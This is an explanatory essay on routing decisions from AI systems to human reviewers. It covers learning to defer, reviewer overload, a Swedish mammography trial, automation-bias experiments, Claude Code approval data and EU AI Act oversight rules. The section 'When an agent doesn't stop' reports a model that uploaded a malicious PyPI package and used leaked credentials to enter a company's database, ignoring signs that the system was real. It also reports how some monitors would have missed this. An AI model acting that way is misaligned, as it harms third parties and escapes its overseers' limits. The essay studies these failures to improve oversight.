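A confidence trigger sends people the cases a model is least confident about, which doesn't help if people do even worse than the model on those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model uses its own record and that of the person who would receive the case to learn when to pass it on.

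One example is a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a case to a doctor. The program is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence trigger would pass those to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is especially good at recognizing some other condition, the program should pass on those cases even when its confidence is fairly high.

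The difference shows up in what the program learns to minimize. Let *g* be 1 if the program passes a case on and 0 if it answers. The loss for each case is:

- Confidence alone: (1 − *g*) × program's loss + *g* × γ
- Learning to defer: (1 − *g*) × program's loss + *g* × doctor's loss

Here γ is a fixed penalty for handing off any case, as in Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the doctor's loss is the same for every case. Otherwise, the program has to predict this doctor's chance of being right about this patient, which is *s* in the cost rule.

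Suppose a clinic sees 100 cases of each of these kinds, and a confidence trigger passes on any case where the program is less than 75% sure:

| | Program right | Doctor right | Confidence trigger | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible unpigmented melanoma | 60% | 50% | Doctor | Program |
| Ordinary mole | 97% | 95% | Program | Program |
| Unusual medical history | 80% | 95% | Program | Doctor |

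Both methods give the doctor 100 cases. The confidence trigger leads to 227 right answers out of 300, and learning to defer leads to 252.

The doctor may also have information that the program lacks, such as the result of a further test, so the program has to estimate the doctor's accuracy without it. If the doctor makes more errors with one group of patients, a less biased program should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer improved accuracy and fairness, but they simulated the decision-makers because real records of people's decisions were hard to obtain.

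In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train a system both to classify cases and to learn when to defer. Their training loss extends the one most classifiers already use and is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data, minimizing it leads to the best possible rule for deferring. Later work, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and extends, lets a system choose among several experts with different costs and strengths.

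These methods need cases with a record of both the expert's decision and the right answer. A hospital may have thousands of them, but a company that has just released an AI agent has almost none. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar errors. Their method also assumes that a person always gives the same case the same quality of attention. Real reviewers may do worse late in the day or when most of the cases they see turn out to be fine.

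### The load on reviewers

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 need a person's attention. A trigger catches 90% of those 50 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest, which sounds accurate:

- Real problems sent to a reviewer: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5
- Total: about 543, of which 45, or 8%, are real

The false alarms outnumber the real problems because harmless actions are much more common. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 18 hours.

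Reviewing about 12 actions for each real problem could still be a good use of time if the problem is a deleted customer database. But a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 92% of the time and would rarely see any sign of a mistake.

A less sensitive trigger can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose one catches only 80% of the real problems but raises false alarms on 1% of harmless actions. It sends reviewers about 140 actions, of which 40 are real problems. If reviewers stop half the real problems in the first trigger's longer queue and 80% of those in the shorter queue, they stop about 23 with the first trigger and 32 with the less sensitive one. The less sensitive trigger does better whenever the shorter queue raises the reviewers' success rate by more than an eighth.

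### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that an AI system can direct people's attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that an AI system gave each examination in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without further help and then saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the highest-risk 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

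An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Only about one in 14 of these examinations showed cancer, close to the 8% share of real cases in the agent example, but the radiologists kept paying attention. Finding rare cancers among healthy images is their ordinary work, and this queue had about 12 times as many cancers per examination as screening overall.

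In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They measured *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
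| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Screen readings (interim results) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The interim groups were almost equal in size, so AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support would not raise their rate by more than 20%, and it did.

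The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the routing. The improvement in detection probably came from the marks and from knowing the score, because removing the second reader from most examinations would not by itself be expected to find more cancers. The routing reduced the work. All the reading took place at one center, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

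Breast screening has features that an AI agent's work often lacks. Radiologists answer the same question about every image, and a biopsy or later diagnosis eventually shows whether they were right, so the researchers could measure how many cancers the routing missed. An agent, by contrast, may edit a spreadsheet in one hour and email a supplier in the next, and nobody may ever find out that it chose the wrong supplier. A radiologist also read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and the AI system decided only whether a second radiologist should read it too. Most plans for overseeing AI agents involve deciding whether to include a person at all, which the trial did not test.

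The task also has to be easy to check. Sánchez suggests that AI support works in screening because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked on complex cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If those scores are a fair guide, passing such cases from the model to a doctor would have made the answers worse. But the trial used six written cases, and a doctor with a real patient can ask questions and examine them.

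### Does the reviewer deliberate?

Passing a case to a person may not add the deliberation it is meant to add. A reviewer who reads an AI system's answer has also received a fast answer, and may accept it as readily as people accept "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. In the two main experiments, 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated it. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the harder questions, so they had little to judge by except how the explanation sounded.

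Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their opening words matched the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing uncertainty when confidence was low. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is an easy improvement to any review queue, but when the model is confident and wrong, the wording will reassure the reviewer.

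People also adopt wrong AI answers to questions they could work out themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from Frederick's test. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. People consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the no-chatbot level when the chatbot was right and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time.

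Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which may be too harsh. If those gains and losses held for any mixture of right and wrong answers, the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% (15/40) of the time. Someone who just wants good answers could sensibly trust a chatbot that is usually right. But a reviewer helps only when the AI system is wrong, which is when accuracy fell. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they did on each problem did not remove the effect.

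Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's health was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic.

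An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a small study, ten British radiology readers detected 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when an AI system had examined the same images and failed to mark the cancers. A trigger may likewise make people less careful about whatever it doesn't flag.

One remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and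 did not take longer overall. Answering first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at recognizing which answer is right. They may become attached to their own answers.

Asking the reviewer a more specific question may help more. In Meyer and Frederick's bat-and-ball experiment, people rarely got the price difference wrong unless they had worked out the prices themselves. A reviewer who did not produce the answer may therefore be well placed to check it, if the system asks something like "Is this the account the customer named?" instead of "Approve?"

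### Approving an agent's actions

Agents can pass a decision to a person by stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own models to classify activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

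This suggests that difficulty prompts the agent to ask questions. As Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. A complex task offers more chances to ask, and an agent that often asks about design choices may still not ask before running a dangerous command.

People gradually stop approving actions one at a time. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. So they were still supervising, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works only for actions that a person can still undo after noticing them.

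Users who see permission prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which its engineers call approval fatigue. The figure alone is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless.

In a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that reviewed each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

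The two reviewers hardly complemented each other:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. The company also doesn't report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in this test, so the results aren't enough to fully judge it as a trigger.

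If testers had caught dangerous commands at the same rate in the example with 10,000 actions, they would have stopped about 6 of the 45 real problems that reached them. A better trigger could have made little difference, because detecting an error doesn't help if the next step fails to correct it, as with the hint about "10 cents".

The same users examine some requests much more closely. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they spotted a danger, but rejecting it does show that they read it. Plans come up rarely, concern what the user wants and are written for a person to understand. A prompt to run a shell command is often one of dozens, and judging it may take technical knowledge that the user lacks.

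Anthropic now lets the automated check handle most actions by default. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The user therefore sees fewer requests, and each one comes with a reason for concern. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

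### When an agent doesn't stop

An agent that asks a person only when it thinks it should can fail to ask when its judgment is worst. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

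In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. It once wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the site was probably part of the simulation.

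Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized evidence that the system was real by showing fresh copies of the same model the result of each action without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The information needed for a good trigger was therefore available, but how the model interpreted it depended on what it had already decided to do.

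Better monitoring would not have been enough either. When the researchers edited the run to include stronger signs of a real system, the model said much more often that its target might be real (88% of the time instead of 11% in one test), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

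Reminders also wore off quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restating which systems were in scope, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since that message. A rule given at the start of a long task may have little effect hours later, when it matters.

These tests are limited because models graded most of the results, and some of the continued misbehavior may come from harmful steps already in the edited transcripts. The incidents also occurred in exercises where the models had been told to attack something, which is unusual. Another model in the assessment did stop once it realized its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point.

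Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose that agents govern themselves by reasoning about a set of rules before each important action, then proceeding, changing course or escalating to a person. They argue that this works better than imposing rules from outside, much as people follow principles they have made their own more reliably than rules enforced by surveillance. But they concede that a model doesn't absorb rules as people do and has to reason from them afresh each time. That reasoning failed in the PyPI incident.

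An agent's decision to ask for review comes from the same process as the action under review, so an agent that has misunderstood its situation will probably also misjudge whether it needs help. Training that rewards finished tasks further discourages asking, because stopping to ask can look like failing to finish. The agent's requests for help are still useful, since they can catch problems that nobody else would notice. A sensible rule is to let the agent request extra reviews but not cancel any that are already required, however confident it is.

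The other triggers have to come from outside the agent. They can include fixed rules for irreversible actions, a separate model that checks each action, and random audits of the actions that pass. The separate model also needs some independence from the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the agent's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A newer set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably in tests.

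### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Software that reads mammograms can therefore count as high-risk, while a general programming agent usually would not.

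Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

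Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, and EU lawmakers took up the proposal.

Article 14 doesn't specify which outputs a person must review or what share of errors reviewers must catch. Users can refuse any action at a permission prompt, yet Anthropic's testers let through more than 86% of the dangerous commands. A company can test whether its own reviewers do better by planting known errors among their cases and counting how many they stop.
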